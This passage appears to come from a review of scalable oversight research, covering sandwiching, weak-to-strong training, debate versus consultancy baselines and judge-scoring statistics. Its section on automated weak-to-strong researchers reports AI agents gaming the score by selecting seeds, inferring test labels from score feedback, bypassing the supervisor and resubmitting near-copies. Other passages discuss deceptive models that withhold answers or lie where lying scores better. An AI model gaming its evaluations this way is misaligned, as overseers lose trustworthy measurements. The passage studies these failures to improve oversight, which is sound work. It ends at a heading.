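This suggests asking people only about the cases where they are likely to do better than the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where raters classified 1,918 sentences written by a chatbot as accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people. Giving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to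 91.3% if they could see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Also showing them the AI's verdict with its reasoning or confidence didn't help, because they followed the verdict even when it was wrong.

The team chose the confidence cut-off using the same labelled sentences, so the method's design relied on the answer key. A cut-off chosen without the key might work less well. The approach also doesn't address wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

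### Who counts as a non-expert

The two people Bowman and colleagues left out seemed unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. Leaving them out made sense, since a person who beats the model can't stand in for a supervisor who knows less than it does. But it also lowered the average score without help, which would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY with all five people in each group. A separate qualifying test, with a cut-off fixed in advance, would avoid choosing participants by the same scores used in the comparison.

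Time limits are an easy way to create non-experts, because the same people can act as experts when they have longer. But someone who hasn't had time to read a story can still understand a quotation from it immediately, while someone who knows no Lojban may not be able to tell whether a quoted rule applies. The five-minute limit is therefore a reasonable model of someone reviewing a large amount of AI output, but a poor model of someone who lacks the knowledge to judge it. The gap between non-experts and experts also depends on how many minutes the experimenter allows.

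Whether participants can look things up matters just as much. The people who chatted with the assistant could not search the web, and they started 20 points below it. The ten who researched similar questions without AI help finished only two points below GPT-4. Non-experts also improved in the study by Jain and colleagues, where the accuracy of people without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% as the pool of raters gained practice. By then, the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference.

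Some researchers now simulate the non-experts. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a method that helps people specify a website by asking them a series of simple questions. In the main experiment, one model played the user and another marked how well the finished specification matched what the user wanted. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the specification, the share of requirements met rose from 0.359 after ordinary conversation to 0.554. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose only from 0.565 to 0.618. The simulated user worked from a complete description of the intended website, whereas real people often haven't decided what they want in that much detail. The team also checked its simulation against real users, but these scores come only from simulated ones.

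None of these experiments used a model that was trying to mislead anyone. The 2022 assistant backed down when participants corrected it, sometimes even when the participants were wrong. In the 72 cases where people got the right answer despite the assistant's original mistake, the assistant had often contradicted itself, and in 20 of them it had argued for the right answer during the chat. A deceptive model could keep its answers consistent. Bowman and colleagues saw debate as a harder test because a debater on the wrong side has to make the best case it can for a false answer. An experimenter could go further and train a model to give answers that non-experts accept and experts reject.

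### When models overtake the experts

Sandwiching stops working when the experts no longer know better than the model. Suppose experts mark yes-or-no answers and are right 90% of the time. A model that was always right would score 90%, and a model that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts would score 100%. An experimenter who used these marks to compare oversight methods could choose the one that best reproduced the experts' errors.

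It can be hard to tell when this has started to happen. Jain and colleagues' AI rater disagreed with the answer key on 12.3% of sentences, and each disagreement counted as an AI error. But the key came from human raters, and although the team considered them high-quality, they may have been wrong about some of those sentences.

Experts also disagree. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional work, experts from each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing which came from a model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts made mistakes independently, each expert would be right about 82% of the time. A grading model agreed with the experts 66% of the time and was much cheaper. But its developers had trained it to grade as the experts do, so it is unlikely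 to reveal the experts' mistakes.

In the astronomy pilot *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items from abstracts. Their agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two leading AI models agreed at 0.60, but they could share the same misreading, and the human labels were too inconsistent to check them against. The researchers proposed using fewer labels with stricter definitions, and measuring human agreement before scoring any judge.

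Models have clearly overtaken experts on some problems in mathematics, as OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts showed. However, software can check a formal proof in mathematics, and there is no equivalent check for medical advice or research plans.

Cotra anticipated the problem in an appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, asking what to do once a model is better than everyone at something like picking stocks. Cotra proposed doing most of the development while experts can still mark the results. If the same tools had worked in several fields, for participants of varying ability and without drawing on the experts' knowledge, Cotra saw no particular reason why they should fail when a model goes from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better.

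That is plausible for a small step, and experimenters can test part of it now. They could have beginners, students and junior professionals supervise the same model in the same way, and have senior specialists mark all the results. If the beginners' results are nearly as good as the junior professionals', the method may well keep working a little beyond the specialists' own knowledge. If results get steadily worse as the gap in knowledge widens, there is little reason to expect the decline to stop once nobody can mark the answers.

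## Weak-to-strong tests: a small model stands in for the human supervisor

Sandwiching experiments need participants, who are slow and expensive, and experts, whom models are starting to overtake. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the people with a small language model that supervises a much larger one. A test then needs only computing time and a dataset with known answers, and researchers can repeat it with any pair of models. The small model labels examples for the large model to train on, but doesn't question it the way sandwiching participants do.

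### The procedure and the score

One of the datasets was SciQ, a collection of simple science questions. The researchers converted it into a task of judging whether a proposed answer was correct. Half the answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%. They then split the data in half. The small model, the supervisor, trained on the first half with the true labels, then labelled each answer in the second half with a probability of being correct. The large model, the student, trained on the second half with only those labels. A separate copy of the large model trained on true labels to provide the ceiling. The researchers scored all three models on test questions that none of them had trained on.

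The score is the performance gap recovered, which is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the ceiling's gain over the same supervisor. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or 50%. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative score.

This score doesn't show how large the gap was. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) recovered 70% of the gap on a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. The supervisor's accuracy was 48.8%, the student's 50.2% and the ceiling 50.8%, so the 70% was a gain of 1.4 points. None of the models could do the task, since guessing would be about as accurate. On SciQ, the gap was only 3.4 points, so each extra point of accuracy added 29 percentage points to the share recovered. Papers that report the share of the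 gap recovered should also report the three accuracies.

The ceiling isn't a true upper limit either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reran the experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the original tasks. On average, the supervisors scored 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling models 86.3%, so the students recovered about 46% of the average gap. But the supervisors were right about some questions that the ceiling models got wrong, and the students answered 42.2% of those correctly. The researchers estimated that a student combining what both models knew would score 89.2%. Measured against that estimate, the students recovered only a third of the gap.

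### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their supervisors were very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half.

The results were worse on the other two tasks. In chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when student and supervisor were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, the share recovered fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign for a method meant to supervise models far more capable than people. In reward modelling, where the model had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person had preferred, students usually recovered only about 10% of the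 gap. This was the closest of the three tasks to real supervision, because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

The chess experiment also tested the large model without fine-tuning, a comparison that the recovered gap leaves out. Some students with very weak supervisors had positive scores because they beat their supervisors, but they did worse than the untuned model, so training on the labels had made them worse. A weak-to-strong test needs this comparison for the same reason that a debate test needs direct answering.

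The best result on the language tasks came from a change to the training objective called the confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own judgement:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that an answer is correct, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability, and $\hat{f}_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for being far from a target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises to 0.75 for the largest students. At that weight, if the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct but the student's prediction rounds to 1, the student trains towards 82.5% instead of 30%.

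With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovered gap from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, as one would expect of a method that favors the student's answers over the supervisor's. It has been less reliable elsewhere. When *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tested it with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student recovered 61% of the gap on SciQ, 27% on CosmosQA (a reading dataset), and −11% on BoolQ. The paper's own method, which uses a classifier to estimate whether the strong model already knows the answer, raised the BoolQ result to 15%.

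Burns and colleagues had more success on chess with bootstrapping, in which the small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a still larger one. Bootstrapping helped the largest students most. It made little difference on the language tasks and none in reward modelling, and no method they tried worked in every setting.

### Where the true answers enter

Weak-to-strong tests use true labels to train the supervisor, train the ceiling model and score the results. No true labels would be available for a target question. Developers could still train a student, because human supervisors would label the examples from their own judgement. But without a ceiling model or a way to score the results, developers couldn't calculate how much of the gap the student had recovered or tell whether it had improved on its supervisors at all.

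Training the supervisor on true labels probably also makes it a better supervisor than a person would be. Burns and colleagues found that their small models were typically well calibrated, meaning that answers they rated 80% likely to be correct were correct about 80% of the time. People who never find out whether their answers to such questions are right have no chance to learn this calibration. The participants in the 2022 sandwiching experiment were badly overconfident even though they got feedback after every question.

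The confidence loss also uses a little ground truth. It adjusts the cut-off for rounding the student's predictions so that exactly half the answers in each batch count as correct. Half was the right share because the researchers had used true labels to balance the datasets. They reported that adjusting the cut-off usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few settings. With unbalanced data, they would have estimated the share from the supervisor's labels, which could be wrong.

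Some later methods use true labels more directly. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of true labels to train a network that predicts which of the supervisor's labels are correct, based on the supervisor's internal activations. The student then learns only from the labels that the network predicts are correct. This is reasonable if people can check some questions of the relevant kind, but they could supply true labels only for those questions, and the network would then have to detect mistakes on harder ones.

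Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that simply filtering out wrong labels can also leave the student with a poorer set of questions to learn from, so that it generalises badly to hard questions. Their method improves both the labels and the questions, and some of their models recovered the whole performance gap in mathematics.

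In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers to see whether they would get better at hard ones. The models improved on average, but on the hard puzzles they did no better than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions, however, often did well on questions of all difficulties. So for some tasks, even perfect labels on the questions people can check may not be enough to teach a model to answer harder ones.

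### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues named two main differences between their experiment and people supervising a superhuman model. They called one imitation saliency. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing is good at predicting what people will say, including when they are wrong. If people then train it on their own labels, it may learn to predict the labeller's answer instead of the correct one. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and the larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than the smaller ones did. This could inflate the recovered gap, because a student that can't copy its supervisor's errors may give answers closer to the truth.

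In one experiment on SciQ, the researchers built supervisors that used only some of the features available to the students, so that the students could reproduce their answers exactly. The students barely improved on these supervisors. When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random, keeping the number of errors the same, the students were much more accurate than the labels they learned from. Random errors have no pattern to learn, so they tend to cancel out over many examples.

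A harsher test added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct," so copying the supervisor took no skill. The average recovered gap fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. This is a worst case, because in real use the question wouldn't include the supervisor's verdict. But a model that can reliably predict the verdict is in nearly the same position, and the method recovered very little of the gap in this test. The 80% figure is therefore best reported alongside this result.

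Goel and colleagues found a related pattern without building artificial supervisors. Students gained most on tasks where they and their supervisors started out making different mistakes. The correlation between the similarity of their mistakes and the student's gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The study compared models only with other models, so it isn't clear how similar a human supervisor's mistakes would be to a student's.

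Collecting more labels doesn't solve the problem. Burns and colleagues pointed out that with unlimited data, a student trained in the ordinary way should imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) similarly proves, in its own mathematical framework, that training on weak labels doesn't give a consistent estimator, meaning one that approaches the right answer as the data grow. This proof is compatible with the positive results, since a student can beat its supervisor without ever getting close to the right answer.

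The most direct check on whether small models are a good stand-in for human supervisors would use human labels. Burns and colleagues suggested having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results resemble those from small-model supervisors. Adults could still mark the answers.

### Answers already in the training data

The other mismatch is pretraining leakage. The large models' pretraining data probably included questions much like those in SciQ, with answers. It also included chess games, but only by players rated 1800 or higher, who are at least strong amateurs. The weak labels may therefore have served as little more than a reminder of tasks that people did well in the pretraining data. No person has written superhuman answers that could be included in a future model's pretraining data, so its best knowledge may be harder to bring out.

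A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI Superalignment weak to strong generalization* suspected that leakage explained much of the result, citing how well the large models did when prompted with a few worked examples or none. For the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with full training on many tasks.

Burns and colleagues had already tested for leakage in the original paper, using photographs. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were built on DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, recovering 57.8% of the gap, and a stronger one reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 41.5%. Leakage of labels can't explain these gains. But people find this task easy, and photographs of the same kind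 of object tend to look alike, so a model can group them without labels. A model may not be able to pick out subtle security flaws in programs this way.

Theory also gives pretraining a central role. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has already brought it close enough to a good solution. The student then improves for a while before levelling off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. If that is right, the method depends on pretraining, and the experiments may have given the student too much help from it.

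Both mismatches concern whether the student can find the right answer. Burns and colleagues also assumed that the pretrained model would not be deceptive, so their results don't cover a student that knows the answer and withholds it.

### Adding debate

Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgement, so researchers can combine it with weak-to-strong training. Lang and colleagues had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debate each question for three turns, with one assigned to each side. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the true labels, with the debate transcripts as part of its input. Four such supervisors, each given different debates, labelled new questions, and the large model was trained on the average of their labels.

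On SciQ, the share of the gap recovered rose from 44% with ordinary weak labels to 76.5%, and on BoolQ from 51% to 69%. Most of the improvement came from using four supervisors with different debates. A single supervisor with debate transcripts recovered only 50% on SciQ and 56% on BoolQ. Four supervisors that shared the same debates did little better than one, so the variety of arguments seems to have mattered.

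The comparison with consultancy is less informative. Consultancy recovered 44% on SciQ, but the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, which the researchers acknowledged made it a weak baseline. The accuracies are also close, at 92.6% for debate and 91.5% for consultancy. The experiment shows that debate transcripts can help train a supervisor when true labels are available for that training, which is different from training debaters to persuade a weaker judge.

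### Making the recovered gap the target

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 were told to raise the recovered gap. They raised it from 0.23 to 0.97. The 0.23 was the human result, from two of the researchers, who had spent seven days tuning earlier methods. A chat model with half a billion parameters supervised a base model with four billion, mainly on predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred. The agents had no access to the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server as often as they liked, and it returned the recovered gap. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000.

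Wen and colleagues acknowledged that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods rather than for measuring how well the chosen one performs. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose 150 methods each truly recover 20% of the gap, and random measurement error has a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest score would be about 33% on average. Chen and colleagues gave the same warning about their later study of automated researchers, where the top score was the best of roughly 150.

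Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some tried many random seeds and kept those that scored best, and some worked out test labels from changes in the score. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the supervisor. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic reported that the team had detected and disqualified such entries. But the researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Shortcuts in the mathematics and programming data also passed tests meant to catch them, which used questions from a different distribution.

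*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes similar behavior in an agent that decided its hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-copies of the same method in a row, hoping for a lucky score. In the run the researchers considered most successful, the score reached its maximum almost immediately. The agents could not raise it any further, so they designed harder tests of their own.

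The transfer results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had developed the methods on chat data. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, about twice the human-tuned result. Another method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made programming worse. The researchers allowed some retuning of settings on the new datasets, so the tests weren't entirely fresh, but the results suggest that the best method does not depend only on quirks of the chat data.

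Nobody has shown that the result carries over to a large commercial model. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced a gain of half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic described the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspected that they had failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, having tried only one simple way to do so.

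Even if the 0.97 were accurate, the two mismatches would remain. The agents' methods relied heavily on the strong model's own predictions and internal representations, and the search favored whatever worked against one small model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues handled selection more carefully in their later work on other alignment failures. They used the benchmark hidden from the agents to choose among the leading methods, then ran a further test that they had not used for any selection. A comparable weak-to-strong study would choose the method first, then score it once on new tasks with labels written by people.

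## Choosing what to compare debate with and how to score it

In a weak-to-strong experiment, the obvious baseline for the student is the supervisor whose labels it learned from. Researchers testing debate have to choose a baseline, usually direct answering, assigned consultancy or open consultancy. Debate can do better than one of these and worse than another on the same questions. The choice of scoring method can also change the result.

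### The judge without any arguments

When debate beats direct answering, the significance of the result depends on what the judge can see. If the debaters quote from a passage hidden from the judge, the judge of the debate has evidence that a judge working alone lacks, so a win may show only that some evidence is better than none. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this the weak baseline problem. Direct answering is harder to beat when the judge and debaters all see the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues wrote that a clear win over direct answering on such tasks would be strong evidence for debate, but they found little or no advantage with model judges.

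A debate also gives the judge both the strong model's answer and arguments about it. An experimenter can separate their effects by showing the judge the answer without the arguments. Elasky and Nakasako reported in February 2026 that seeing the answer accounted for all of the improvement over direct answering in their experiments. A team that had compared debate only with direct answering would have attributed that improvement to the arguments.

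### Roger's objection to assigned consultancy

In assigned consultancy, half the answers the consultant has to defend are wrong, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will have 50% accuracy, however much the model knows.

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) objected that comparing debate with assigned consultancy makes debate look good. Roger described assigned consultancy as roughly a one-round debate with one side removed at random, and said debate should almost always beat it. Roger thought researchers should compare debate with consultancy in which the model chooses what to argue for, because that is what someone who wanted an answer from a knowledgeable model would use.

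Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. If the consultant argues for the right answer with probability $q$, the judge's accuracy is

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$$

In assigned consultancy, the model argues for the right answer half the time, so $q$ is 0.5 and the judge is right 50% of the time. If the model argues for what it believes and knows the right answer 90% of the time, $q$ is 0.9 and the judge is right 74% of the time. A debate accuracy of 70% is therefore 20 points higher than assigned consultancy but 4 points lower than consultancy in which the model argues for what it believes.

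The judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones in either consultancy, because both are equally persuasive, so open consultancy's extra 24 points come entirely from the model. With a model that was right only 80% of the time, open consultancy would score 68% and debate would score higher, even though the judge was the same. A judge who accepted every answer from the original model would score 90%, better than any of the three methods.

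Roger's own proposal is closer to that last option. It trains the consultant to be as convincing as possible, then uses whichever answer the consultant picks. Kenton and colleagues tested something weaker. They prompted the consultant instead of training it, and they scored the judge's verdict. They also reused their assigned consultancies, selecting those in which the consultant had been given the answer the model would have chosen. *Confirmation bias* uses a similar untrained version and notes that even this is hard to beat reliably.

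Roger argues for letting a possibly dishonest model choose its answer on the grounds that, if true answers are easier to defend, a model trained to persuade will learn to choose them. In one example, a judge reads only Spanish, and few of the available quotations are in Spanish. In a debate, the judge usually understands neither side and has to guess. But a consultant who doesn't know the judge's limitation does best by always arguing for the truth, in case the judge can tell which answer is right. Following the consultant's choice then gives the right answer every time, even though the judge can rarely recognise it.

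A commenter who works on scalable oversight disputed the premise. A non-expert might find arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational equally plausible, and only see the difference when the two sides answer each other. Where the false argument is more convincing on its own, a consultant who wants to persuade will choose it every time, while a consultant who is assigned a side will defend it only half the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, because how arguments interact often matters, but thought that experiments would have to show when and on which tasks.

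### The case for assigning the answer

Scalable oversight is partly a precaution against models that don't argue for what they believe, but current models usually do. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when free to choose, argued for the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. This honesty gives open consultancy a high score, which is little evidence of how it would do with a dishonest consultant. Kenton and colleagues meant assigned consultancy to simulate a bad case of training on human feedback, in which the feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

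One of the researchers behind the original consultancy experiments gave another reason in the discussion of *Open consultancy*. The experiments were meant to measure how much information a judge gets from each method of supervision. If the judge already knows that the model is right 90% of the time, the judge has little left to learn and any difference between methods will be small. Starting from 50% makes a difference easier to detect. The same researcher argued that open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the model picks the answer it expects to win with and defends it against the next most promising one. On this view, the 70% and 74% in the example aren't comparable, because only the judge in open consultancy learns which answer the model prefers.

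Random assignment is still a crude way to simulate dishonesty. A deceptive model would lie on questions where the judge seemed likely to believe it, while an assigned consultant also has to defend answers that are easy to refute. The consultant may also argue poorly for wrong answers because its developers trained it to be truthful. Tests with assigned consultants could therefore overestimate how well a judge would handle a deceptive model.

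With either form of consultancy, it helps to report the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, because readers can then work out the overall accuracy for any mix. In the example, accuracy would be 80% on right answers and 20% on wrong ones in both consultancies. In real data, these figures can differ between the two, because a model tends to choose wrong answers on hard questions, while random assignment spreads wrong answers over easy and hard ones. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this was why their judges did worse on wrong answers the consultant had chosen than on wrong answers it had been given.

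Debate can also be compared with double consultancy to test whether it wins only because the judge hears both sides. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but the consultants don't respond to each other. *Confirmation bias* describes this method in its review of earlier work. It was the strongest comparison in the study that introduced it. If debate beats double consultancy, the debaters' responses to each other are probably helping.

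Any of these comparison methods can also score low because it was set up poorly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate led open consultancy by 14.0 points with one pair of models. A simpler judge prompt improved consultancy and left debate about the same, which cut the lead to 7.3 points. The paper treats the smaller figure as more reliable. A team that had spent far more time improving its debate prompts than its consultancy prompts would have had no way to tell that part of the original lead came from the judge prompt.

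### Scores for unbalanced answers

Accuracy works well when right and wrong answers are equally common, but in open formats they usually aren't. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) mentions a judge in open consultancy who agreed with the consultant every time and was 60.8% accurate because the consultant was right that often.

The table shows three invented judges, each ruling on 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. The first accepts everything, and the second accepts 90% of answers at random. The third, a discerning judge, accepts 75 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the wrong ones.

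| | Accepts everything | Accepts 90% at random | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 82% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 82% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The discerning judge is less accurate than the one who accepts everything and barely more accurate than the random one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so neither of the other judges gets more than 50%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends this measure for evaluating model judges. Youden's J is the same measure rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

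Macro-F1 averages two numbers. One is twice the number of right answers accepted, divided by the number of answers accepted plus the number of right answers. The other is the same calculation for wrong answers and rejections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses this score because one-sided advocacy makes judges more likely to agree, a tendency that accuracy can hide. The judge who always agreed and was 60.8% accurate had a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

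Julian Michael, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected in the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge* that F1 favours judges who accept and reject about equally often. Suppose half the answers are right. A judge who accepts at random half the time has a macro-F1 of 0.50, and one who accepts at random 90% of the time has 0.40, though neither can tell right answers from wrong ones. If consultancy makes judges accept more often, debate could score higher without helping them judge better.

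The team accepted the point and checked. For the pair of models with the 14-point lead, random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would have scored 0.498 after debate and 0.487 after consultancy, so the judges' agreeableness explained about one point of the lead. Debate led on every score, but its lead was about twice as large in balanced accuracy (14.3 points) as in plain accuracy (7.6 points).

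The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the verdicts and the truth, with each coded as 0 or 1:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{J\,\sqrt{b(1-b)}}{\sqrt{r(1-r)}}$$

Here $J$ is Youden's J, $b$ is the share of the answers that are right, and $r$ is the share that the judge accepts. For a judge who accepts everything, the formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. The discerning judge in the table has a correlation of 0.45. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would be 0.63, but balanced accuracy would be the same. The correlation in the table is lower because only 8 of the judge's 23 rejections are correct, which matters to anyone who has to act on a rejection.

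No single number shows which mistakes a judge makes. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting false acceptance and false rejection rates alongside accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* considers false acceptance worse in training because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejection only withholds a reward.

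### Change from the judge's prior belief

If a judge gives probabilities before and after a debate, the experimenter can measure how far the debate moved the judge. *Confirmation bias* measures this shift as the change in the log-odds of the correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A move from 50% to 80% adds 1.39, and so does a move from 90% to about 97%, because both multiply the odds by four. The log-odds of complete certainty are infinite, so the researchers capped probabilities at 1% and 99%.

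They also measured how far people moved towards the model's answer, whether or not it was correct. After chatting with the model, people moved by 1.51 on average when its answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Final accuracy alone would not have shown that the conversations also made people more confident in wrong answers.

Scores based on probabilities can rank groups differently than accuracy does. In the same experiment, the people who read arguments for both answers were slightly more accurate than the others, but their Brier scores were significantly worse, at 0.376 against 0.329. A researcher who chose the score after seeing the data could have reported either group as better. *Confirmation bias* preregistered its main tests, which limits this kind of choice.

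### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think that judge accuracy is the wrong measure, because oversight is supposed to give the AI a reason to be honest. They give the example of a method they call OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. With today's mostly truthful models, this would be more accurate than any method that relies on a weak judge, though it involves no oversight.

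They propose comparing what the AI earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after hearing the AI argue for that. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If $p_\top$ is 0.8 and $p_\bot$ is 0.6, the agent score difference is $\log 0.8 - \log 0.6$, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because its judge believes a lying AI as much as a truthful one.

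This would settle the earlier example. If the judge gives 80% to whatever the consultant argues for, consultancy scores zero, and nobody has to decide how often the consultant lies. In a debate where identical debaters speak at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side the AI is on, so $p_\bot$ is $1 - p_\top$. If the judge gives the true answer 70%, the score is $\log 0.7 - \log 0.3$, or 0.85. Direct answering is scored from what the judge already believes, since an AI rewarded for matching those beliefs would argue for them. In a small trial with 100 questions and one model judge, debate scored highest and consultancy scored lower than direct answering.

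The measure also has weaknesses. The experimenter still needs an answer key to know which argument was truthful. The AI has to play both an honest and a dishonest agent on request, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on models doing this reasonably well. An average can also hide the questions on which lying scores higher. If honesty scores slightly higher on nine questions and lying scores much higher on the tenth, the average may still favor honesty, but a model that can tell the questions apart will lie on the tenth.

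Accuracy matters to anyone who will act on the verdict. A judge who believes true claims with probability 0.08 and false ones with probability 0.06 gives the same agent score difference as one with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The first judge rejects nearly everything and would be useless to a hospital deciding which treatments to offer. If each judge accepts claims at those rates, and half the claims are true, their accuracies are 51% and 60%. It makes sense to use the agent score difference when the verdicts will train a model, and accuracy, reported with the mix of right and wrong answers, when people will rely on them.

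### How many judgments

Suppose judges are right 74% of the time after consultancy and 84% after debate. These were the accuracies in the human study that, according to Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, introduced consultancy as a comparison. The number of independent judgments needed in each condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

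The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With accuracies of 74% and 84%, the formula gives about 256 judgments per condition, or 512 in total. Detecting a rise from 74% to 79% would take about 1,125 per condition. An experiment with 60 judgments per condition would usually miss even the ten-point difference, so a null result would be little evidence about debate's effect.

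The formula assumes that each judgment is independent, which is rarely true. A careful person tends to be right on many questions and a careless one wrong on many, so a person's twentieth judgment adds less information than a new person's first. If each person makes $m$ judgments and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If each person makes 20 judgments and the correlation is only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the experiment needs about 500 judgments per condition, from 25 people, instead of 256.

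Repeated judgments on one question have the same problem, because the same misleading quotation or mistake in the answer key can affect all of them. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.2 between judgments on the same question, an experiment can never provide more information than 100 independent judgments, however many people take part. Adding questions would help more than adding judges.

An analysis can allow for both kinds of repetition by treating people and questions as random samples from larger groups. This was the planned analysis in *Confirmation bias*, but some of the statistical models failed to converge, so the paper also reports simpler analyses. Using the same questions for debate and consultancy also helps, because their difficulty then affects both. With human judges, each question has to go to different people in the two conditions.

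Collecting thousands of verdicts from model judges is cheap, but the verdicts may be far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was worth only about two independent ones, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

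## Running debates before human judges

Irving and colleagues designed debate for human judges, whose verdicts take much longer to collect than a model's. Most of the evidence from human judges comes from six studies published between 2022 and 2026. The two earliest found that arguments didn't help the judges. The four later ones reported a benefit, but they also changed the debaters, the comparison and in some cases the questions, so the different results could have several causes.

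### Two null results in 2022

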